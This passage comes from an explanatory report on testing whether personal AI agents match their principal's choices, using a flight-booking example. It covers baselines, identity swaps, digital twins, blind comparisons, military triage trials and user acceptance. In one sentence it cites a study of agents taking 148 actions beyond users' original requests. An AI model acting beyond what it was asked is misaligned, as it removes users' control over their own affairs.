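This is (0.84 − 0.76) ÷ (0.88 − 0.76), or 0.67, when the reference is her own consistency, and 0.44 when it is the 94% limit.

Even that is uncertain, since the agent's lead over the baseline is only eight bookings. Suppose the agent alone matched Ines in 16 bookings, and the baseline alone matched her in 8. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time. A hundred answers can therefore show that an agent is much better than chance without showing whether it has learned anything about its principal. A developer with many users can pool their results to test whether a calibration method works in general, but that doesn't show whether it worked for Ines. The resuscitation study had the same problem, because its agent matched only three more choices than the majority's answer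 did.

The most revealing bookings are the 24 in which Ines departs from the majority. The baseline gets all of them wrong by definition, and her agent got 16 right. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) scored language models in this way. Its 32 trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness, and chose one reply or "neutral". Each model was given between one and eight of an annotator's judgements and predicted others. On the items where an annotator disagreed with the consensus, about a fifth of the total, the models predicted the annotator's answer 36% to 37% of the time. The paper presents this as evidence that the models were predicting individual preferences, since a model that followed the consensus would score zero. But choosing one of the three answers at random would have scored 33%.

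Across all items, the models were also not clearly better than predicting each annotator's most frequent answer. The models were from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. He and colleagues also found that annotators who often disagreed with the consensus were harder to predict. People with unusual tastes have the most to gain from a calibrated agent, and an average over many users may overstate how well the agent will serve them.

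A fair baseline should be designed to work without information about the person. Deleting that information from the finished agent is easier, but an agent that expects it may perform badly without it. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with a small language model that sorts a user's news articles into 15 categories, given six of the user's earlier articles. Removing the earlier articles only at test time lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, but a model trained from the start without them was only 2.3 points less accurate than the model that had them. About half of the apparent benefit therefore came from using a baseline that had not been trained to work without the articles.

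### Scoring an agent on the wrong person

In an identity-swap control, the tester scores an agent built for one person against another person's answers. If Ines's agent agrees with her on 84 bookings and with a colleague, Marek, on 83 of his, it has mostly learned how travellers in general choose. The tester can also score Marek's agent against Ines's answers, which has the advantage of keeping her consistency and the difficulty of her bookings the same in both tests.

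*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when simulated answers that perfectly reproduce a population's answers are reassigned among the people at random. The averages and spread stay the same, but the answers no longer carry any information about which person would give which answer. A developer who reports only that a thousand agents chose the same mix of flights as a thousand customers hasn't ruled out that each agent's choices are unrelated to those of its own customer.

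He and colleagues replaced the examples given to the models with another annotator's judgements. Accuracy fell from 47.7% to 45.0% on harmlessness and from 51.5% to 47.1% on helpfulness. Both drops were larger than chance would readily explain, so the models had learned something about individuals, but most of their accuracy remained after the swap.

A large drop can mislead too. In the news task, Romanova and colleagues replaced each user's earlier articles with other people's:

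| Earlier articles came from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user | 79.4% |
| A random other user | 69.2% |
| A similar user | 75.8% |
| Several other users, matched for category and content | 78.4% |
| Nobody (model trained without them) | 77.1% |

Swapping in a random user's articles lowered the model's score by about 10 points. These articles are usually about different subjects, and the model scored nearly 8 points lower with them than with no articles. Most of the drop therefore came from misleading information, so it is not strong evidence of personalisation. When the swapped articles were matched for category and content, the drop shrank to 0.9 points. For users whose data had not been used in training, the advantage of their own articles over a similar user's was 0.65 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 2.2.

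If Marek flies long-haul with his family, his real bookings differ from Ines's in much more than his preferences. An agent calibrated to his bookings might do badly on her work trips because it has little experience with short flights. Swapping between people who book similar trips avoids this problem. Human-in-the-loop simulation makes this easy, because Marek can answer the same 60 simulated bookings that Ines answered. The two calibration sets then differ only in the choices made, so any drop in agreement after the swap comes from those choices.

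### Digital twins at Columbia

A digital twin is a language model that has detailed information about one person and answers questions as that person would. A team at Columbia University built Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for making such twins, from about 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. Wang and colleagues report that the twins' average accuracy in the first test was 71.7%, or about 88% of the participants' own test-retest consistency. That test didn't compare the twins with simpler agents.

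A larger study did, and it is the source of the 0.748 accuracy figure mentioned earlier. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects including privacy, hiring algorithms and the sharing of misinformation, and 1,784 took part. The researchers recorded 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article, and put the same questions to the twins and to versions of the model given less information. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* announced the work's publication in *Science Advances*.

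| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An agent given hundreds of a person's answers was 0.014 more accurate than one given no information about the person. Its improvement over an agent given 14 demographic facts was so small that it could easily be chance. Normalised accuracy did not show this because it compares an agent with the person, not with an agent given less information.

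The twins do somewhat better in the correlation column, though a correlation of about 0.20 is still weak. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. Peng and colleagues explain how it can rise without accuracy improving. Suppose two people of the same age and background rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model with only demographics gives both a 3 and is off by one point each time. A twin with full data might answer 3 and 5, which is still off by one point each time but puts the two people in the right order.

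The twins' answers were also too much alike, varying less than the humans' answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of the model given no information about the person than to those of its own human (0.175 away compared with 0.252, on a scale from 0 to 1).

Better models might not have helped much. The team tried several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation was 0.232. They also trained a conventional statistical program on the same detailed records and 650 other participants' real answers to each outcome, but its correlation stayed below 0.29. So the records seem to have held limited information about these outcomes. The revised interview study found clearer signs of individuality, but its agents had information more closely related to the questions. Together, the results suggest that what a developer asks the principal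 matters at least as much as how many questions there are. For example, sixty flight bookings would probably predict Ines's next flight better than her answers to 500 questions about her personality.

### Patterns across many choices

An agent can get the best possible expected score on each choice and still change the person's overall mix of choices. Suppose Ines also lets an agent book her dinners when she travels. She eats Italian food on 70% of evenings and other food on the rest, in no predictable pattern. The agent gets its best expected score, 70%, by booking an Italian restaurant every night. An agent that copied her mix at random would agree with her only 58% of the time, although its bookings over a year would be much closer to her usual mix. Consistently picking the most likely option lets an agent predict Ines better than she predicts herself, but it also removes variety that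 she may value.

Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, looked for such changes in the choices that agents make for people. Their first study used data from 1,000 Facebook users. For each user, GPT-4o made 50 choices, each between two pages the user already followed. A generic agent was given no information about the user, while a personalised agent was given the user's age and gender, ten other pages the user followed, and a short profile drawn from status updates. The researchers compared both agents' choices with a random pick from each pair.

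The agents could not pick anything the user disliked, but both favoured popular pages. This made users' selections less distinctive, by 0.21 standard deviations with the generic agent and 0.08 with the personalised one. Personalisation therefore helped people stay different from one another, but it also reduced the variety of topics each person got by 0.31 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for the generic agent.

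In the second study, 348 people chose 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a list of 150, and the agents chose the same number for them. The generic agent's selections were again far less distinctive than people's own, but this time the personalised agent's were more distinctive than people's own, by 0.74 standard deviations, and less varied than the generic agent's. An agent would produce this pattern if it exaggerated what sets a person apart and ignored their other tastes, for example by picking only obscure science fiction for someone who mostly likes science fiction.

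A tester can look for this flattening by comparing totals as well as individual choices. Ines and her agent each chose 70 nonstop and 30 connecting flights, so the agent hasn't narrowed her choices in that respect. It might still have put her on one airline 60 times when she would have chosen it 35 times. Matz and colleagues found that the flattening was stronger when agents made choices one after another than when they made them in a batch. A booking agent normally handles one trip at a time, so the tester should run it that way before counting its choices.

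## Blind comparisons of the agent's choices and the person's

Ines's agent picked a different flight from hers in 16 of the 100 test bookings, and all 16 lower its agreement rate. Ines may have made the mistake in some of these cases, since she changed 12 of her 100 choices when she went through the bookings again. A blind comparison can help identify those cases, because the judge has no reason to assume that the person was right.

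Testers can run a blind comparison in three ways:

| Design | Judge | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Preference test | The principal | Which of these choices do you prefer? |
| Delegation test | The principal | Which of these decision-makers would you let decide for you? |
| Recognition test | People who know the principal | Which of these answers did the principal give? |

In a preference test, Ines would see a booking with two flights marked and say which she prefers. One might be her agent's pick, and the other might be her own pick from a month ago or the population baseline's. In a delegation test, she would review a series of bookings by each unnamed decision-maker and say which decision-maker she would let book her travel. In a recognition test, her colleagues would see several flights for one trip and try to identify the one Ines booked.

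### What hiding the source changes

People may judge a choice differently if they know a machine made it. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, cite two studies with opposite results. Bigman and Gray found that people would rather leave life-and-death decisions to a human than to a machine. Candrian and Scherer found that people were more willing to delegate to an AI than to a human, and thought the AI less likely to act in its own interests. Labelling the agent's choices could therefore raise or lower its score for reasons unrelated to the choices themselves.

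Hiding the source also keeps Ines from favoring an answer because it was hers. If she knows that she picked flight A last month, she may defend it. She may also abandon it, as in the nine reversals in the resuscitation study, where participants knew which recommendation was the agent's. Blinding works only if Ines has forgotten her original picks, so the tester should wait at least a few weeks. Asking her which pick was hers is a poor way to check that she has forgotten, because people sometimes accept a choice they never made as their own, an effect called choice blindness.

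Blinding doesn't stop a person from favoring the better-written answer. If the agent's pick comes with a fluent paragraph of reasons and Ines's comes with "cheaper", she may prefer the agent's because of the paragraph. Smith and colleagues gave some of their 263 participants reasons for a decision-maker's choices and gave others none. Trust was lower without reasons (odds ratio 0.64), though a difference of that size could be chance (p = 0.10). The gap was, if anything, larger when the person disagreed with the choice, which doesn't support the paper's conclusion that explanations help most when the person already agrees. It is safest to show Ines the flights in one format, without reasons.

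Blinding also doesn't remove a person's preference for the wiser option. Suppose Ines picked a flight without noticing that another airport was nearer her meeting, and the agent picked a flight to the nearer airport. When she later compares the two flights, she may prefer the agent's, even though the agent failed to predict her choice. A preference test therefore partly measures which choice a person endorses, and an agent can do well on it by choosing better than the person does.

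### Judging the 16 disagreements

When Ines and her agent pick the same flight, she has nothing to compare. The tester can learn something new only from her blind judgements of the 16 disagreements, and adding the 84 agreements to the score obscures the result. If each agreement counts as a tie worth half a point to each side, the agent has 42 points out of 100 before Ines has judged anything. It would score 42% if it lost all 16 disagreements, and 48%, which looks nearly equal, if it won only 6 of them.

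The tester shows Ines the 16 bookings again, with two flights marked A and B in random order. The third flight should stay on the screen, because an extra option can change how she judges the other two. The tester also mixes in bookings where her agent and the baseline agent differ, so that she can't assume one of the marked flights is always her own earlier choice.

Suppose she prefers her original choice in 10 of the disagreements and the agent's in 6. A sign test asks how often a split at least this uneven would occur if each judgement were a coin toss:

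p = 2 × P(10 or more heads in 16 tosses) = 2 × 14,893 ÷ 65,536 ≈ 0.45

So the 10 to 6 split isn't evidence that Ines prefers her own choices. It also isn't evidence that the agent's choices are as good as hers, because 16 judgements are too few to detect anything but a very lopsided preference. The split would have to be at least 13 to 3 for p to fall below 0.05. If Ines would prefer her own choice in 62.5% of disagreements in the long run, the tester would need about 125 disagreements for an 80% chance of detecting that preference. At 16 disagreements per 100 bookings, that means nearly 800 bookings.

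The split also doesn't show why the agent and Ines disagreed in each case. The agent may have made an error, in which case Ines will consistently prefer her own pick. She may be undecided, in which case her answer will change from day to day. Or the agent may have chosen better, in which case she will consistently prefer its pick when she looks again, because her original answer was a slip or she had missed something.

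Very different mixtures of these can produce the same 10 to 6. Either of the earlier explanations for Ines's 88% consistency would do so:

- She is undecided about 24 bookings and certain about the rest. Her indecision then accounts for about 12 of the 16 disagreements, and only 4 are agent errors. In the blind test she chooses her original flight in those 4 and in about half of the other 12, which makes 10.
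- She has a preference in every booking but departs from it about 6% of the time. About 10 of the disagreements are then agent errors. In the other 6, Ines slipped and the agent picked the flight that she usually prefers. The expected split in the blind test is again 10 to 6.

The agent made 4 real errors in one case and 10 in the other. Asking Ines to judge the 16 disagreements twice, a few weeks apart, would help to tell these apart. If her judgements are independent of one another, the expected results are:

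| | Own choice both times | Agent's choice both times | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided about 24 bookings | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Slips in 6% of all bookings | 9 | 5 | 2 |

The last column is the best clue, because she would change her mind often only if she were undecided. With so few bookings, the evidence may still be unclear, and four changes of mind would fit either explanation. The tester can learn more by asking for her reasons before revealing who picked which flight. If she chose the agent's flight twice and mentions the nearer airport, the agent probably accounted for something she missed. If she chose her own flight both times because the agent's arrived after her children's bedtime, the developer has found a preference the agent doesn't account for.

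The same method can compare the agent with the population baseline. Ines's test answers matched only the agent in 16 bookings and only the baseline in 8, so the two agents disagreed on 24. The tester can find such bookings without her help by running both agents on as many trips as the simulator will produce. Ines then needs to judge only those where the agents differ, which uses her time much better than judging another hundred bookings chosen at random.

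Blind comparisons will not find mistakes that the agent has learned from its principal. If Ines and the agent both book a 45-minute connection that she will regret, the judge never sees the booking because their choices agree.

### DARPA's In the Moment programme

The largest body of work on delegation tests comes from In the Moment, a DARPA programme that began in 2022. It concerns military triage, in which a medic with too few supplies decides whom to treat first. Experienced medics disagree about such decisions, so researchers have no agreed correct answers to score an algorithm against. DARPA drew on medical imaging, where radiologists disagree about the exact edge of an organ and researchers accept an algorithm's outline if it falls within the range of outlines that experts draw. The programme's founding document, DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), equates trust with a person's willingness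 to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm.

DARPA originally planned to have triage professionals judge an algorithm modelled on someone else. The experiments that followed were closer to the test needed for a personal agent, because each participant judged agents set to match or not match that participant.

The researchers did not try to copy a medic's choices directly. They described each medic by a few attributes. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, used four:

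- merit focus, the extent to which a medic puts patients first or last according to their moral responsibility for what happened
- affiliation focus, the extent to which a medic favours patients close to the medic's own unit
- personal safety, the priority a medic gives to staying out of danger
- search or stay, the tendency to look for more casualties instead of treating the ones already found

Researchers measure an attribute with probes, which are short scenarios that force a choice. The scenario in *ALIGN* with the injured thief and the person who tried to stop him probes something very like merit focus. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes an early set of 62 scenarios. Cognitive scientists wrote them and labelled each option as high or low on an attribute.

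One choice says little about a medic, so researchers combine the answers to several probes. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, turned each person's answers into a probability distribution, which shows both where the person usually falls on an attribute and how much the person varies. They did the same for each agent and measured the distance between the two distributions P and Q with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

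divergence = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)

Here M is the average of P and Q, and KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The divergence is zero when the person and the agent have the same distribution. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 probes per scenario. That was more than they could ask of participants, so they used far fewer and smoothed the results.

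The developers then set an agent to a target, meaning a chosen value for each attribute. In the method described in Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, a language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a simple formula selects the option closest to the target. Suppose the target is 0.8 for merit focus and 0.2 for affiliation focus. Treating the bystander rates 0.9 and 0.4, and treating the thief rates 0.3 and 0.1. The distances are

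bystander: √((0.9 − 0.8)² + (0.4 − 0.2)²) ≈ 0.22

thief: √((0.3 − 0.8)² + (0.1 − 0.2)²) ≈ 0.51

so the agent treats the bystander. Hu and colleagues had used a cruder method, which described the attribute in the prompt and combined several answers. Even so, the share of choices that fitted the target rose from about 50% to between 83% and 86% with the best of their models, which are now very old. That only shows that developers can steer an agent towards an attribute. Whether the medic whose profile supplied the target will like the agent's decisions is a separate matter.

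In the delegation tests, Cohn and colleagues showed participants the decisions of several unnamed decision-makers without saying whether they were human or AI. They included an aligned agent set to a target close to the participant's own profile, a misaligned agent set to a target far from it, and a baseline agent with no target. Participants rated how much they trusted each decision-maker and how willing they would be to delegate to it.

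### Results with medics

In the first structured experiment, Cohn and colleagues tested 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics on two attributes: the priority given to saving as many lives as possible and the priority given to patients' later quality of life. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. The researchers thought that about 12 probes per attribute had been too few and that participants had often found the scenarios unclear.

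The researchers repeated the study with injury severity scores added to the scenarios, and showed participants the options each decision-maker had turned down. This time alignment predicted trust and delegation for saving lives but not for quality of life. When they changed how they scored the attributes and reanalysed the same data, alignment predicted both. Because they developed the new scoring method after the old one gave a weak result, it probably fits this data better than it would fit new data, so the quality-of-life finding needed to be tested on a new sample.

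McVay and colleagues have since reported stronger results, using other attributes. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and analysed data from up to 64. Alignment predicted trust whether the agents were set on one attribute (r = 0.22) or several (r = 0.23). It also predicted whether participants would rather delegate to the aligned agent than to the baseline (odds ratio 2.75). At that ratio, one more unit of alignment would turn an even chance of preferring the aligned agent into a 73% chance. When participants had to choose between the two, they picked the aligned agent 85% of the time. Kitware gives 85% as the programme's goal for its second phase, up from 60%.

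In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, participants had 1.87 times the odds of giving a higher trust rating to a decision-maker who had chosen as they did in a similar case. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) also links alignment to trust in medical triage.

A correlation of 0.23 is weak. Squaring it shows that alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. This is compatible with 85% of choices going to the aligned agent, because medics can prefer the same agent while differing widely in how they rate both. For example, a trusting medic might rate the aligned agent 4.5 out of 5 and the baseline 4, while a wary one rates them 2.5 and 2. Both prefer the aligned agent, but knowing an agent's alignment hardly helps to predict its rating, because the rating depends mostly on who gives it.

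Some invented figures show that the two results fit together. Suppose medics' general levels of trust have a standard deviation of 1 point. Each medic rates the aligned agent half a point above the baseline on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of 0.48 from one comparison to the next. The share of comparisons that favour the aligned agent is then the probability that a normal variable falls above −0.5/0.48, which is 85%. The correlation between alignment and trust over all the ratings is

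r = 0.25 ÷ √(0.25² + 1² + 0.34²) ≈ 0.23

where 0.25 is the standard deviation that alignment contributes and 0.34 is the random variation in a single rating. A small preference that nearly everybody shares can therefore produce both of the programme's figures. The 85% shows how consistently medics preferred the aligned agent, and reveals nothing about how strongly.

### What the medics' preference means for a personal agent

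The 85% also doesn't measure how often the aligned agent would make the same choice as the medic. Medics compared it with an agent that had no information about them, and an agent can win that comparison while making many choices they would not. The probes also helped the aligned agent because they were designed to bring out differences in the attributes, so medics mainly saw decisions on which the two agents were likely to differ. In routine triage, two competent agents would probably treat most patients in the same order, and a medic might not notice which one was making the decisions.

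The researchers set each agent to the nearest available target rather than calibrating it to a medic from scratch. In the first experiment by Cohn and colleagues, for example, there were 14 to 16 targets. A medic whose merit focus is 0.6 might get an agent set to 0.8 because no target is closer. The results are therefore evidence for matching people to ready-made profiles, which Clatterbuck and colleagues expected to work for attitudes to risk. They don't show whether a finer match would earn more trust. It might, because the nearest target fits some people badly, but a rough match might already capture most of what medics notice.

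Willingness to delegate depends on more than shared preferences. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person weighs an agent's values against its accuracy and its reach (the actions available to it). Ines might sensibly prefer an agent that fits her taste less well but has information about tomorrow's rail strike. In the triage tests, the decision-makers faced the same patients with the same options, which kept differences in accuracy and reach small. A delegation test between two commercial booking agents would mix the effects of values, accuracy and reach.

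McVay and colleagues also checked whether the attribute scores from the probes predict behaviour, by putting medics into a virtual-reality scene with fewer constraints than a text scenario. The scores predicted the order in which medics treated patients, whom they evacuated, how they tagged casualties and how they responded to a threat. This supports the description of the medics but doesn't test the agents, because nobody compared what an aligned agent would have done in the scene with what its medic did.

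*Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes trials of the method that Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory ran with British forces in Colchester and at Brize Norton in October 2025. The researchers measured participants' attributes in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality, and showed them decisions by a "medic" that was either aligned or misaligned with them. Participants learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. The laboratory announced no results when it described the trials in March 2026.

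### Telling Daniel Dennett from a model of him

In the best-known recognition test, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writing. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers to each from the model without selecting the best ones. Participants saw the five answers to a question and tried to pick out Dennett's.

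Random guessing would identify Dennett's answer 20% of the time. The researchers expected 25 experts on his work to reach 80%, but the experts reached 51%. Readers of a philosophy blog did about as well, at 48%, and people without a philosophical background scored close to chance. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

If experts either recognised an answer or guessed among all five, the share they recognised was

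(0.51 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) ≈ 39%

That is very low for people who had studied Dennett's work, and current models write far better than GPT-3 did. But the model had four chances to produce a convincing answer to each question, while an agent acting for someone usually gets one. Under the same assumption, experts choosing between Dennett's answer and a single answer from the model would have been right about 69% of the time.

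A recognition test can also measure how well the model imitates a person's style rather than whether it matches their views. Superficial details, such as the names "Dave" and "Jerry", helped experts on some questions. Such details can let a judge spot Dennett's real answer even when the model has taken exactly his position, and a judge can miss the real answer when the model has imitated his style but got his view wrong. An agent that writes email in Ines's name needs to sound like her as well as decide like her, so a mismatch in either matters. For flight bookings only the decision matters, and a list of flights has no style that could reveal who chose it.

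The result depends on how well the judges know the principal. If Ines's colleagues can't tell her bookings from her agent's, the agent may be very good, or the colleagues may never have noticed how she travels. Even close relatives often don't know what a person would choose, as the studies of medical surrogates showed. The tester can check whether the colleagues know Ines's habits by also asking them to tell her bookings from the baseline agent's. If they can do that but can't tell hers from her own agent's, calibration has captured something about Ines that they recognise. If they can't do either, the test can't show whether the agent matches her.

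## What user acceptance shows

A developer with millions of users can't ask each of them to choose between 100 flights and then judge the disagreements blind. It is much easier to measure user acceptance by asking users whether they are satisfied or counting how often they change what the agent did. Another advantage is that these measures cover real bookings as well as simulated ones. However, people can accept an agent for many reasons besides its fit with their preferences.

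### Four measures of acceptance

Suppose Ines's agent books 50 real flights for her in a year. Her approval could show up in four ways:

- satisfaction rating: a score she gives the agent, such as 6 out of 7 for how well it represents her preferences
- share left standing: the bookings she leaves unchanged ÷ all the bookings the agent makes
- override rate: the bookings she changes ÷ the bookings she checks
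- willingness to delegate: what she would let the agent do without asking her, or which of several agents she would let decide

If Ines checks 20 of the 50 bookings and changes 4, she leaves 92% of all the bookings unchanged, and the override rate among those she checked is 20%. The 30 bookings she never looked at raise the first figure and don't affect the second.

Even the override rate will usually be lower than the rate of mismatches. Ines overrides a mismatched booking only if she notices that she would have preferred another flight and thinks the change is worth the trouble:

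override rate = mismatch rate × chance she notices × chance she acts

If 16% of the agent's picks differ from the user's, and she notices half of these and changes half of the ones she notices, then the override rate is 4%. That suggests 96% agreement, when the actual rate is 84%. A developer could also lower the override rate by making bookings harder to change, and the agent would appear to have improved.

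If Ines overrides a booking, that is good evidence that it didn't match her preferences, unless something else changed, such as the time of her meeting. If she leaves a booking in place, that is much weaker evidence of a match, even if she approved it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that when people set their own permission rules for an agent, they approved 133 of the 148 actions that went ahead outside their original requests.

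Satisfaction ratings carry some information about personalisation. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people who repeatedly asked a language model for relationship advice rated personalised versions higher for personalisation than a control version. With the larger of the two effects (d = 0.79), a random user of the personalised model would give a higher rating than a random user of the control about 71% of the time. So people could tell that the model had information about them, but that doesn't show that it would choose as they would.

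Ratings can also stay mostly the same when an agent's influence changes. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that adapting an AI to a user's context changed the decisions people made with its help. Of their eight ratings of the AI, only perceived influence clearly changed. Ratings also don't necessarily rise steadily as the match improves. Participants in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026) generally preferred an agent with a detailed profile of them to a generic one, but they tolerated errors only up to a point. Past that point, an agent could seem like a distorted version of the person, which may be more unpleasant than an agent that doesn't resemble them at all.

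A high rating is hard to interpret without another rating to compare it with. In *CogniPair* (2025), 20 people watched AI versions of themselves on simulated speed dates and gave them an average of 5.6 out of 7 for how faithfully they behaved. The researchers compared this with 4, the neutral point of the scale. But an agent built for someone else might also have scored well above 4, especially if people believed it was theirs. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) describes an experiment by Denisova and Cairns in which players had a better experience of a game when they expected its AI to adapt to them, even though it didn't adapt. Telling Ines that an agent has learned from her 60 bookings could raise her rating in the same way.

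### Agents for household energy

Fell's study of household energy agents shows how far satisfaction and agreement can diverge. The 12 participants first corrected written portraits of themselves. They then gave their views on three hypothetical energy scenarios and saw their agents' answers. If the answers differed a lot, a program revised the portrait using the participant's comments and reran the test.

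The participants then took a survey about five new scenarios, such as slower charging for electric cars and interruptions to the power supply. The agents answered the same questions separately. Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent did a good job of representing their preferences, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. They gave these ratings without seeing the agents' answers to the new scenarios.

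On those scenarios, some agents took the same side as their principal every time, and at least one almost never did. There was only one direct clash between strong support and strong opposition, but milder disagreements were common. The agents did best on questions where the participants mostly agreed with each other, and a population baseline would also do well on those.

The agents were also more decisive than the people. Some participants chose "neither" when asked whether they supported or opposed a proposal, but no agent ever did, and agents more often gave strong answers. The agents resembled one another much more than the participants did. On numerical questions, people's answers varied widely, while the agents' clustered around the middle of the scale.

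Participants and their agents also gave different reasons. Participants talked about family members or watching television, while agents cited principles such as transparency and choice. One participant opposed a proposal because a sick child might be left without heating, but that participant's agent supported the proposal, subject to "strong transparency and safeguards".

Fell offers four explanations for why people were so satisfied:

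- Testing usually ended in success. If an agent answered badly in the interview, the program revised its portrait until it did better, so most participants finished with a good answer fresh in mind. Some of these repairs were very specific. Agents kept supporting a social tariff, which is a cheaper energy price for people who struggle with their bills, until their portraits stated that the principal preferred other kinds of help.
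- People tend to accept general descriptions as personal when they believe the descriptions were written for them. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect. The portraits were also flattering, and some participants were torn between enjoying the praise and correcting it.
- People value things they helped to make, which is known as the IKEA effect. Participants were excited when their agents got something right and disappointed when they didn't.
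- An agent may express views that its principal would like to hold. One participant wanted the social tariff to vary with the time of day, partly to discourage people from watching television all day. The agent pointed out how hard it would be for some households to change their routines, and the participant said it had captured "everything that I would want".

Fell calls the combination of these an "overtrust engine". The study makes each explanation plausible but doesn't show how much each contributed, because nobody rated an agent built for someone else or one they had not helped to shape. The sample was also too small for statistical tests, and the agents ran on GPT-5, which is no longer a leading model.

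Fell also warns against treating the survey answers as the participants' true preferences. Most people don't have settled views on household energy, and their answers can change from one week to the next. The participant who had opposed social tariffs in the interview was neutral in the survey about a proposal involving one. The agent still opposed the proposal and lost a point, even though its answer was consistent with the interview.

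Changes of mind can't explain all the disagreements. On a proposal to slow down car charging when little renewable power was available, whenever an agent and its person took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the person against. If people had just changed their minds, some disagreements would probably have gone the other way. The interviews hadn't covered car charging, so the agents fell back on general principles. No participant could have noticed this pattern, because each saw only one agent.

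Participants were more cautious about delegating than they were in their ratings. Most trusted their agents, but participants generally wanted the agents to start as advisers that took no action themselves. A developer who reported only the ratings would miss that caution.

### Choosing between two agents

Choosing between two agents requires a comparison, which might make the choice more informative than a rating. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether people choose the agent that matches them better. The 267 U.S. adults in their analysis first chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to make such choices for them. Next, they decided whether an agent should choose for them based on their past choices or their instructions. Finally, they made their own choices in 13 new pairs.

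Other tests could use two features of this experiment. Participants could win real money from either their own choices or the agents', so they had a reason to choose carefully and write useful instructions. They also didn't know that the researchers would use their last 13 choices to score the agents, so they couldn't try to help an agent pass.

| What the agent knew | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
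| Written instructions | 71% |
| Past choices | 74% |
| Instructions written by an AI from the past choices | 73% |

The agents in the table used Claude Opus 4.5, and the results were similar with GPT-5.4. As few as two well-chosen past choices matched the performance of a person's own instructions. People seem to have left useful information out of their instructions, since instructions that an AI wrote from the same choices worked about as well as the choices themselves. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to each person's past choices, reached 75%.

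The agent given past choices matched preferences better for 46% of participants, the agent given instructions did so for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Excluding ties, only 56% of people delegated to the agent that matched them better, which isn't distinguishable from chance (50%, p = 0.133). Most people (82%) chose an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but they greatly overestimated the difference between the two. People who relied on their instructions thought, on average, that these worked better than their past choices, but their past choices actually worked better.

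The 56% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The two agents disagreed on about a quarter of the test questions, or roughly three per person, so those three questions decided which agent counted as better. Suppose that one agent would be right in 60% of disagreements in the long run. It would win at least two out of three with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 0.65

So even a person who always knew which agent fitted them better would appear to be right only 65% of the time. A 13-question test is too short to show that people can't tell the agents apart.

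More importantly, participants chose an agent before seeing either one make a decision. They had to predict whether their choices or their instructions would be more useful, which is hard without having tried either. The medics in the delegation tests had seen each decision-maker at work, and they usually preferred the aligned one. Ines may therefore choose well between two agents if she has reviewed their bookings, but her choice between two sign-up options mostly shows what she expects of them.

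### Choice blindness

Another way to measure acceptance is to show Ines a flight and ask, "Is this what you would have chosen?" But she could say yes to a flight she had turned down because of choice blindness, the failure to notice that an outcome differs from what one chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants spotted only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when the researchers included every later sign of suspicion. Some participants praised features that only the rejected face had. Explanations for the swapped photographs were as detailed and confident as those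 for real choices.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found much the same with judgements of AI-written text. Fifty people each picked the better chatbot reply from each of 20 pairs. Four times per person, the next page showed the reply they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked for their reasons. Participants did not point out the swap in 182 of 200 cases (91%).

People can notice a swap without reporting it. In Wu's study, 34.5% of the explanations fitted the reply the person had originally picked, so some memory of the choice had survived. Another 21% fitted the swapped reply, and these are the only clear cases of people giving reasons for a choice they never made. The rest were too vague to fit either reply (35.5%) or pointed out the swap (9%).

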